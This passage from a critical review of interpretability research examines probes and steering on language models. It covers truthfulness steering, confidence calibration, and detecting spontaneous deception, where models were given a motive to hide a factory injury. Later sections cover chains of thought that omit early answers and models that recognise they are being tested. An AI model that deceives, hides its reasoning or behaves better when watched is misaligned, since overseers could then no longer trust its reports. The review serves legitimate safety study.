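In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested the answers a model writes, using the original LLaMA 7B and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. An attention step consists of several "heads" that work in parallel, and they trained a probe on each head's output. The best probe told true answers from false ones 83.3% of the time. They report that the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, but the two tasks differ, since guessing is right half the time when judging answers and far less often when writing them.

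The method picks the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token, shifts each head's output towards truthful answers by 15 standard deviations. Because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The table shows results when each method could use 5% of the questions.

| LLaMA 7B | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice |
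|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Steering | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Both | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |

With half of the questions available for finding directions, steering doubled the main score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Steering LLaMA itself along random directions raised its score only from 30.5% to 31.2%. Using the probes' weights as directions raised it to 34.8%, and using the difference of averages raised it to 42.3%. Marks and Tegmark also found that the difference of averages worked better than probe weights.

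Steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text and, judging by the scores, cut the share of informative answers from about 97% to 89%. Stronger steering produced more replies of "I have no comment". Multiple-choice accuracy, which depends on whether the model gives a true answer the highest probability, hardly changed. Some of the gain may therefore come from more cautious writing rather than better access to facts. But caution can't explain all of it, since the same directions raised multiple-choice accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 points on three other sets of questions.

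The result supports the idea that LLaMA could give more true answers than it normally does. But a few worked examples in the prompt did better than steering, without access to activations. That fits the view that the model loses much of the information when it produces the answer.

### Errors that steering does not repair

Evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions. They trained probes to predict which answers were wrong, then steered the models along the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, using three strengths in each direction. Steering didn't correct any wrong answers in any model.

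The probes weren't very good. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.671, while a score computed from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens reached 0.752. This score beat the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, by 0.02 to 0.10 according to the paper's results table, though the abstract gives a maximum of 0.157. The probe's one advantage is that it can flag a question before the model writes anything, but its AUROC for Qwen at that point was only 0.630.

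The failure to correct any answers is weaker evidence than it seems. Steering adds the same vector whatever the question, so it can't supply a fact the model never learned. If the probes mostly detected hard questions, steering along their directions wouldn't produce the missing answers. A correction rate of exactly zero is also suspicious, because Roy and colleagues report that it stayed at zero even when the model sampled its tokens at random, and a second random attempt should correct a few wrong answers by luck. They don't show that steering changed the text at all, and they accept that steering at one token and one layer may have been the wrong intervention.

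The comparison with token probabilities is more informative than the steering result, and supports the view that those probabilities already contain most of what a probe can find. The steering result fits the sceptical view that the probes track something that merely accompanies errors, but steering would give the same result if the models didn't know the answers.

*Interpretability without actionability*, the study of clinical hazards, corrected some errors by steering Qwen along the difference between detected and missed hazards. Strong steering recovered 19 of the 79 hazards Qwen had missed and lost 4 of the 65 it had caught. At a tenth of that strength, steering recovered five and lost five, while a random direction recovered seven and lost seven. A different method, changing 20 hazard-linked features at a single layer, had no effect on any reply.

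The probe's AUROC of 0.982 probably overstates how much hidden knowledge there was to recover. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were messages from real patients. A probe that only detected who wrote a case would have an AUROC of about 0.83. A better method of reading the model's replies also raised the share of hazards it caught from 45% to 73%.

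### Recognising an invented name without refusing

Models sometimes fail even when their activations clearly contain the relevant information. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe separated the two without error, yet the model usually made up an answer about the invented ones. Steering the activations along the difference between the two groups' averages made it refuse even less often. Steering along another direction, built from the output weights for cautious and confident opening words, reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. Both directions detected invented names almost perfectly but were nearly perpendicular to each other, so failing to steer with one is weak evidence about the other.

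Neither direction was close to the one that promotes refusals. Galeone and colleagues considered using this angle to predict whether steering would work, but it did not predict that. Llama 3.2 1B had a similar angle and refused every invented name while still answering questions about real ones, so the information must reach its output another way. Gemma's behaviour therefore fits the view that models can represent things they do not express, since a model can recognise an unfamiliar name without having learned to refuse.

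### Detecting deception and controlling it

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) applied both tests to deception in Llama 3.1 70B. One set of prompts instructed the model to answer honestly, to make up facts or to leave them out. The other set only gave it a motive to deceive. For example, the model compiled a factory's safety logs, and a user asked whether an injury had happened when reporting it would bring heavy fines. A smaller model rated the answers for deception from 0 to 100.

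Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with a balanced accuracy of 98.0%, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89.3% on spontaneous deception. For steering, directions taken from instructed deception usually worked better. On the spontaneous prompts, the instructed direction raised the average score for made-up facts from 6.2 to 84.8, compared with 45.9 for the spontaneous direction.

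The best tokens also differed. The table shows the results when Luikham trained probes and found directions on spontaneous deception, then steered away from deception on the spontaneous prompts.

| Activations taken from | Probe's balanced accuracy | Made-up facts (6.2 unsteered) | Omissions (49.7 unsteered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 53.0% | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Tokens of the response | 93.4% | 20.4 | 55.2 |
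| Six random directions | – | 4.1 to 10.5 | 44.7 to 59.9 |

The probe was almost useless at the end of the prompt, where the better steering directions came from. Rescaling may explain part of this. A probe works well only when the difference between honest and deceptive cases is large compared with the variation within each group. Luikham rescaled every direction to a standard length before steering, so even a tiny average difference produced a steering vector as long as any other.

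Whether the response directions fail depends on how strongly they are applied. At half the strength, they lowered the score for made-up facts to 2.3 and the score for omissions to 37.4, both lower than with random directions. Random directions also had a large effect on some measures. They turned 35% of the spontaneous answers that had contained made-up facts into honest ones, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 97% for the instructed direction.

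These results support one of the sceptics' claims, that accurate detection doesn't identify what causes the behaviour. A probe on the response may detect that the text is deceptive rather than what led the model to deceive. But directions found in the model's activations do affect its behaviour, and directions from one kind of deception affect the other, so they are probably not just quirks of the training data. It is less clear what they represent. The instructed direction comes from comparing prompts that order deception with prompts that order honesty, so adding it may work much like telling the model to deceive.

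## Stated confidence and internal confidence

Confidence is easier to check than belief or deception, because researchers can ask a model how sure it is and then count how often it is right. The simplest measure is the model's own statement, either a percentage or a label such as "almost certain". Another is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Researchers often correct this probability by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number, fitted on separate questions, before the softmax.

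*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, established P(True) as a standard measure of a model's confidence. P(True) is the probability that the model labels its own answer correct. A confidence probe uses the model's activations to predict whether its answer is correct. Researchers can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree.

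### Scoring a confidence measure

Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones. The forecasts have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Grouping predictions by probability splits the score, to a close approximation, into three parts:

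Brier = reliability − resolution + r(1 − r)

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's mean probability and its accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy r, so higher is better. The last term depends only on r.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, calculated these parts for 842 questions. Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters answered 28% of the questions correctly, which makes the last term 0.202.

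| Measure | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score. Ghosh and colleagues rescaled it to fit the models' accuracy, and the rescaled values mostly stayed near the average, like the constant rain forecast. An uninformative measure can therefore have a good ECE. The probe did better, but they trained it to predict whether the ten answers would disagree, so a probe trained on correctness might have done better still.

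All these scores compare confidence with how often the model is right. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes a different standard, "faithful calibration", which compares how decisive each sentence sounds with the model's internal confidence in it. Suppose a model is internally 90% sure of answers that are right half the time. It is faithful if it says 90% and calibrated if it says 50%. A probe trained on correctness would learn to output 50%, so a mismatch between its output and the model's stated confidence doesn't show that the model misreports its internal confidence.

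### How the wording changes the answer

A model's stated confidence depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last version, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. They decided in advance to call the measure stable if the rank correlations between versions were at least 0.60. The actual correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and choices, and −0.069 between numbers and choices.

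Part of the reason is that the models stated a confidence of 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, which leaves little variation to rank by. But even those high numbers did not match the models' choices to answer or pass. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, which is positive when p is above two-thirds. A model that was really 90% sure would expect 0.7 points from answering, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had claimed at least 90% confidence.

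Stated confidence had almost no correlation with the probe's score (0.086). Rescaling both for each model and dataset raised the correlation to 0.83, mainly because some datasets are harder than others. The models were fairly small and came from one family, and larger ones may be more consistent.

### Forecasting the news

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case for probes as a source of calibrated confidence. The study, by the interpretability company Goodfire and the forecasting company Eternis, uses Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that Eternis trained by reinforcement learning to predict news events. Each prompt contains a question, some background and usually five news articles. The model reasons in writing, gives a short answer and states the probability that the answer is right. The main test used 3,020 forecasts,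 ten for each of 302 questions.

The probe reads activations at layer 21 of 36, from late in the written reasoning. It measures which features of the activations rise and fall together across the text, rather than using a single token's activation. Sarfati and colleagues repeated the experiment with probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model and test questions | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
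|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, main test | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Sky Sports | 0.089 | 0.064 | – | – |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera | 0.178 | 0.140 | 0.59 | – |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

On the main test, the probe halved the calibration error but was no better at distinguishing right forecasts from wrong ones. The forecaster's stated probabilities were about right below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. Someone without access to the activations could correct much of this overconfidence by replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44. This is similar to correcting a model that always answers YES by changing the cut-off.

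Calibration also depends partly on how researchers build the probe. Another probe on the same model, which learns how much weight to give each token, separated right from wrong forecasts about as well but was persistently overconfident. A well-calibrated probe therefore can't simply be reading out a correct probability that the model had but didn't state.

The GLM results are better evidence of unexpressed information, because the probes also ranked forecasts better for those models. Some of that advantage came from cases where the reasoning had already revealed the answer or a probability. Without those cases, the probes' AUROC was higher by 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the second difference could be due to chance.

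On competition maths problems, a probe on the original Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for token probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues also tested a version trained to state calibrated confidence. The probe still ranked answers best, but after a correction like the one above, the model's stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

### Auditing the forecaster's reasoning

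Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning reflects the evidence behind a forecast. They removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions and compared the results with the original forecasts, averaging three runs per prompt. In 460 of 1,303 comparisons, the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs of the same prompt.

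The 23% figure is rough. The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by word and character overlap, which can miss a short but important edit. With only three runs per prompt, some shifts just above 0.05 are also probably due to chance rather than the missing article.

The result was more reassuring when the prompt included a misleading article written by Claude Sonnet. The forecaster accepted the article's claim and cited the article on 81.2% of 489 questions. It accepted the claim without mentioning the article on only 2.5%.

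Across both experiments, a correctness probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84% of the time, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed. Sarfati and colleagues overstate what the probe does by calling it a "lie detector". The probe and the stated probability both estimate whether the same forecast is right, so they should usually move together. The probe also doesn't show which article caused a change. The researchers learned that by removing the article, and the effect was visible in the stated probability alone.

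### Confidence and the decision to answer

A confidence signal can affect what a model does even if it is a poor guide to accuracy. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured their confidence. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option to decline. In GPT-4o, confidence based on token probabilities had about ten times as large an effect on declining as question difficulty did. Adding stated confidence improved predictions of whether a model would decline for all four models, even though it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

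The researchers trained probes to predict both confidence measures from Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token before its answer. The activations explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence (R² = 0.39) and 58% of the variation in token-based confidence. They predicted each measure largely independently of the other. After controlling for token-based confidence, the activations explained a further 27% of the variation in stated confidence, and after controlling for stated confidence, a further 45% of the variation in token-based confidence.

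The same activations predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token-based confidence. On these questions, the activations contained a lot of information about how confident Gemma would appear and little about whether it was right. This counts against the idea that models generally represent the accuracy of their answers better than their outputs show, although a probe at a later token might have found more information about accuracy.

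Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. But Kumaran and colleagues built the steering direction by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer over declining and cases where it barely did. The direction may therefore represent the decision to answer rather than a judgement that the answer is right. A further analysis attributed 67% of steering's effect to changes in confidence, but its measure of confidence included the probability of declining, which is almost the same as the outcome being explained.

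In the follow-up *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and were only later told that they could either show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Confidence stated on a ten-label scale predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC across eight model-dataset combinations. For token probabilities, the median difference was 0.02.

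Kumaran points out that a difference like this could also arise if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness and the model showed every answer above some cut-off. To check, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted correctness. That it predicted the decision supports the idea of a separate commitment signal. Its failure to predict correctness is less surprising, because stated confidence had contained very little information about correctness beyond the token probabilities to begin with.

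### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

If stated confidence and accuracy are different signals, they might lie along different directions in the activations. Miao and Ungar looked for both directions in three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). They trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts, using prompts that asked only for an answer. They trained another to predict the model's stated confidence, using prompts that asked only for its confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the best R² on unseen questions was 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence.

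The two probes' weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but fails to use it when generating the statement.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the angle alone. Suppose activations consisted of two numbers that were always equal. A probe with weights (1, 0) and another with weights (0, 1) would be perpendicular but always give the same score. The two probes were also trained on different prompts. When Miao and Ungar used differences between average activations instead of probe weights, the similarity reached +0.26 on prompts that asked only for confidence. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. The angle therefore depends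 on both the method and the prompt.

The steering results are more convincing. On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 48.1%. Steering could lower that average to 17.8% or raise it to 87.7%, so the confidence direction does influence the number the model writes. Miao and Ungar use steering to correct the model's stated confidence. A probe estimates the model's accuracy, and steering then moves the stated number to match. They report that this reduces calibration error by a factor of four to seven. The improvement relies on the probe's estimate, so it doesn't show that the model can report its accuracy without help.

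### What a confidence probe detects

A probe trained on right and wrong answers could succeed by detecting that a particular answer is right, that the model is committed to it, or that the question is of a kind the model usually gets right. These usually occur together, so a good overall AUROC doesn't show which one the probe detects.

Much of the evidence suggests that probes detect how difficult the question is. In the forecasting study, probes already reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when an article in the prompt mentioned the answer and 26% to 33% of the time otherwise, so a probe could do well just by detecting whether the prompt seemed to contain an answer.

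In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used probes to read a model's activations between its reasoning and its answer. Across four sets of factual questions, the probes' calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence. But the probes only weakly separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for a Ministral model. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score did about as well as choosing the most common answer.

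Xi and colleagues' result is weaker than that of Gekhman and colleagues, perhaps because Gekhman's team trained their probe on pairs of answers to the same question, where the question's difficulty doesn't help. Xi's team trained theirs on all answers together, where the difference between easy and hard questions is the most useful clue.

Some of what a probe detects may be visible in the question's wording. Ghosh and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier that used only which words the question contained. On factual questions, the classifier matched or beat a probe at the first layer where the probe's predictions became useful in 9 of 11 cases. The probe at the best layer beat the classifier in all 11, although picking the best of 21 layers gives the probe an advantage.

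Difficulty is only part of the explanation. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, contained almost no information about either kind of confidence. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that working through a problem can make confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On maths problems, the stated confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average AUROC of 0.61 before they answered and 0.77 afterwards. In five open models, probes at most layers were also better calibrated after the answer than before it. A question's difficulty doesn't change while a model answers it, so the later measurements must include something about the attempt.

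The probe may be detecting something other than correctness. Xi and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When Qwen3-14B picked the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave it an average probability of 0.67. A probe that detected correctness should have scored these answers low. The high score could instead reflect the model's commitment to its answer, or how often it succeeds on similar questions. Kumaran's work on Gemma suggests that activations contain separate information about commitment and correctness, so what a probe detects probably depends on the labels and comparisons in its training data.

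### Training models to state what a probe reads

Most users can't run a probe on a language model, so it would be useful if the model could state the probe's estimate itself. Xi and colleagues trained models to do this with a method they call self-distillation. Qwen3-14B answered each trivia question 20 times, and the probe scored every attempt. The researchers then replaced the confidence stated in the model's text with the probe's score, changing "around 85%" to "around 66%", for example. They discarded attempts where the new number clashed with the wording and fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the altered texts. The table shows averages over three sets of factual questions not used in training.

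| Source of the stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model, recalibrated on trivia | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Fine-tuned on unaltered confidence | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Fine-tuned on the share of attempts that were right | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's score | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's average score for the question | 0.099 | 0.785 |
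| ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 |

Fine-tuning on unaltered text changed little, so the improvement came from the new numbers. Averaging the probe's scores for each question worked slightly better than using a separate score for each attempt, which again suggests that the probe mostly detects something about the question.

Training on the share of attempts that were right produced a worse result than training on the probe's score, even though the share was the more accurate label. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on information in the activations, whereas the model has to memorise the rest of the variation in accuracy question by question. That would support the view that models contain usable information about their own accuracy. But a model can learn to state its confidence well without copying an internal readout. ConfTuner, an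 earlier method that uses no probe and trains the stated number directly on whether answers are right, did nearly as well on calibration and better on AUROC.

An experiment with a smaller model shows how much the training examples matter. For *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) published the plan and success criteria before testing Gemma 3 4B. The model gave almost every answer the maximum confidence, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.805 for a probe. The training targets were based on how many of ten sampled answers were right, not on the probe.

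The planned experiment failed. Cacioli had kept only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so nearly all the examples called for high stated confidence. The AUROC fell to 0.509, and the model's accuracy on trivia dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%.

In an unplanned second attempt, Cacioli included the questions the model got wrong, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so learning the format alone can't explain the gain. The model had learned to sort its answers into two groups but not to state a calibrated probability. It stated either 5% or 95% almost every time, and was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77.1% of those it rated at 95%. Its overall accuracy was still about 7.5 points lower than before training.

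Such training, if it works, shows that a model can learn to state useful confidence, but not that the statement reports the model's internal state. A model could learn to give low numbers for questions about obscure people, for example, without being able to judge a particular answer. In Xi and colleagues' main experiment, the probe and the fine-tuning also used different versions of Qwen3-14B. The probe's scores came from the version trained for reasoning, and the model that learned to state them was fine-tuned from the base version.

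In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training Llama 3 8B to state calibrated confidence reduced the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy from 52.3 to 4.5 percentage points. A layer analysis suggests that training mainly changed how late layers turn activations into a stated number. This is consistent with the model learning to use information it already had, but that information could still be about the difficulty of the question.

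A better test would steer the activations that the probe reads, while keeping the question and answer fixed, and check whether the stated confidence changes by the expected amount. Researchers would also need to steer along other directions that affect confidence, because Miao and Ungar could change the stated number without changing the information available to the model. If the number followed the probe's direction much more closely than the others, the model would probably be using the information that the probe reads.

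## Early answers and awareness of being tested that the reasoning does not mention

Developers read a model's chain of thought for signs of error or misconduct, but the chain can omit things the model represents internally. A model may keep comparing options in its text after its activations predict its final choice, or it may treat a prompt as a test without writing that it does.

### Answers that activations predict early

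In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers in two open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Both models answered four-option multiple-choice questions. The easier questions came from a corrected version of MMLU and mostly require recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

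The researchers cut each chain of thought at many points and used three methods to predict the model's final answer from the part before the cut. An attention probe reads the activations of all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each one. Forced answering ends the reasoning at the cut, makes the model answer immediately and compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. A text monitor is another language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reads the partial reasoning and names the option the reasoning seems to favour, or returns "N/A" if there is none.

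On new MMLU questions, the attention probe predicted R1's final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over all points in the reasoning. A linear probe on a single token reached 31.9%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%, which is close to chance. The label is the model's own final answer, right or wrong. This avoids the Bissau problem, because nobody has to assume that the model believes the answer recorded in a database.

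Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the probe or the forced answer predicts the final choice much better than the text monitor does. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were both accurate from the start of R1's reasoning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability over 90% before the reasoning began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

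To put a number on this, the researchers compare how fast each method's accuracy rises over the course of the reasoning:

performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

If the probe's accuracy rose steadily from 0.9 to 1.0 while the monitor's rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the rate would be |0.1 − 0.9| = 0.8.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
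|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is very large for R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS. The rate also does not measure the size of the gap it is meant to capture. If the probe rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and the monitor from 0.2 to 0.6, the rate would be zero, even though the probe was 30 points ahead throughout.

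The monitor was also instructed not to solve the question itself and to return "N/A" rather than guess early, whereas the probe and forced answering always produced a letter. On easy questions, R1 is likely to choose the right answer, so a second model that just answers the question would be a useful extra baseline. If the probe predicted R1's choices better than that baseline, the difference would reflect information specific to R1.

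Difficulty seems to depend on the model as well as the question, since a small model apparently has to work out answers that a large one can recall. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on smaller models trained to imitate R1. The probe's average accuracy rose from 55.4% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% for the one with 32 billion, and the smaller models had a smaller gap between probe and monitor in the first half of their reasoning.

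### A decision or a first guess

An accurate early prediction doesn't show that the model has settled on an answer. The probe is trained to predict the answer at the end of the chain of thought. If the model usually keeps its first guess on easy questions, a probe that detects that guess will predict the final answer very well, even if the model would drop the guess after finding a problem with it.

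In one of the paper's examples, R1 is asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, and its early guess does change. Its reasoning at first follows the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the matching option rises to 90%. At step 38, R1 brings up the difference between the two versions, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction switch to another option. A probe confidence of 90% therefore didn't mean that the answer was final. The probes were well calibrated, so about one in ten predictions made with 90% confidence should be wrong.

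In a broader test, the researchers had Gemini mark the steps where the text backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation. R1's probe had at least 90% confidence in the final answer throughout 215 of 522 MMLU responses. These responses contained 2.0 marked steps per 100, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that changes of course appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but a twofold difference is much weaker than that.

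The evidence on timing is even less clear. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. GPQA showed no such pattern, and some of the comparisons for GPT-OSS went the other way. The results also depended on the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count. Written changes of mind are more common in responses where the probe is unsure, but the study doesn't show that they reflect shifts in the activations as they happen.

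When the researchers stopped R1's reasoning once the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the model's MMLU accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and halved the number of tokens. Much of the reasoning therefore added little accuracy, even on the hard questions, where the paper describes the reasoning as genuine. The model may still use this reasoning to check its answer, even if the answer rarely changes. To find out whether it is checking or only appearing to, researchers could insert a sound argument for another option when the probe is confident and see whether the model ignores it.

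Forced answering needs no activations, and in the largest model it did at least as well as the probe. When the two disagreed early in R1's reasoning, the forced answer was right more often on MMLU and slightly more often on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the probe did better on MMLU and the forced answer did better on GPQA, where the researchers used a probe trained only on MMLU. The probe had a clear advantage mainly in the smaller models, perhaps because having their reasoning cut off was unfamiliar to them.

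These results fit the second view better than the first. The model can output its early answer as soon as the prompt demands one, but its chain of thought doesn't mention it. Boppana and colleagues offer a plainer explanation than the pretence suggested by the word "performative". Training rewards these models mainly for a correct final answer, so nothing pushes them to tell the reader early or to keep the text short.

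### Awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Forced answering is less helpful for detecting this awareness, because asking a model whether it is being tested introduces the idea.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what probes detect with what models write. They used six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then checked whether it separated prompts in MASK, an honesty test, from real requests in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations.

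Every model had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer, but picking the best of several dozen layers inflates the result. At some layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5. In Nemotron, the direction worked at the end of the prompt only in the first few layers, where the model has done little processing, which would be consistent with a response to surface wording.

Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate 3,000 of each model's responses to MASK prompts for written signs of test awareness, from 0 for no sign to 3 for adapting to the test. Between 0.2% and 6.1% of each model's responses scored above 0, and at most 0.2% mentioned a test explicitly. The responses stopped at 1,024 tokens, so GPT-5.4 would have missed anything later in a long chain of thought.

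Both measures rose over the stages of training. In the larger Olmo model, the share of responses with any sign of awareness was 0.9% before fine-tuning, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 3.8% after training on preferences and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. In the smaller model, the shares at the same stages were 0.5%, 3.7%, 2.5% and 3.2%. The probe's AUROC rose with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. However, the models that had not been fine-tuned answered without a reasoning mode, which gave them less opportunity to comment on the prompt.

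The measures did not match prompt by prompt. The highest rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B. This sounds lower than it is, because nearly all the judge's scores were zero. If only a share p of responses has a non-zero score, even a perfect ranking gives a correlation of at most about

√(3p(1 − p))

which is 0.39 for Qwen3-32B and 0.07 for Nemotron. The comparison with random directions avoids this problem, and there the probe still did badly. Random directions reached 0.134 in Qwen3-32B and did better than the probe in four of the six models. All the prompts also came from MASK, so they may not have differed much in how test-like they seemed.

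Steering towards the "evaluator" side nevertheless made models write more about being tested. At its strongest, the steering raised the judge's average score by about 0.2 in the larger Olmo model, 0.7 in the smaller one and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-32B, the effect was erratic and many responses were empty. The researchers report in their abstract that the effect grew with each stage of training, but the untuned version of the larger Olmo model responded most. The direction comes from prompts that mention evaluators, so adding it may simply make text about evaluators more likely.

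### Test-like wording

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions with fixed layouts, a format users rarely use in ordinary requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the effect of format by having another model rewrite real user requests as benchmark questions with the same content. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, trained to tell benchmarks from ordinary chats, classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluation. Rewriting the requests in formal language without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to format rather than tone.

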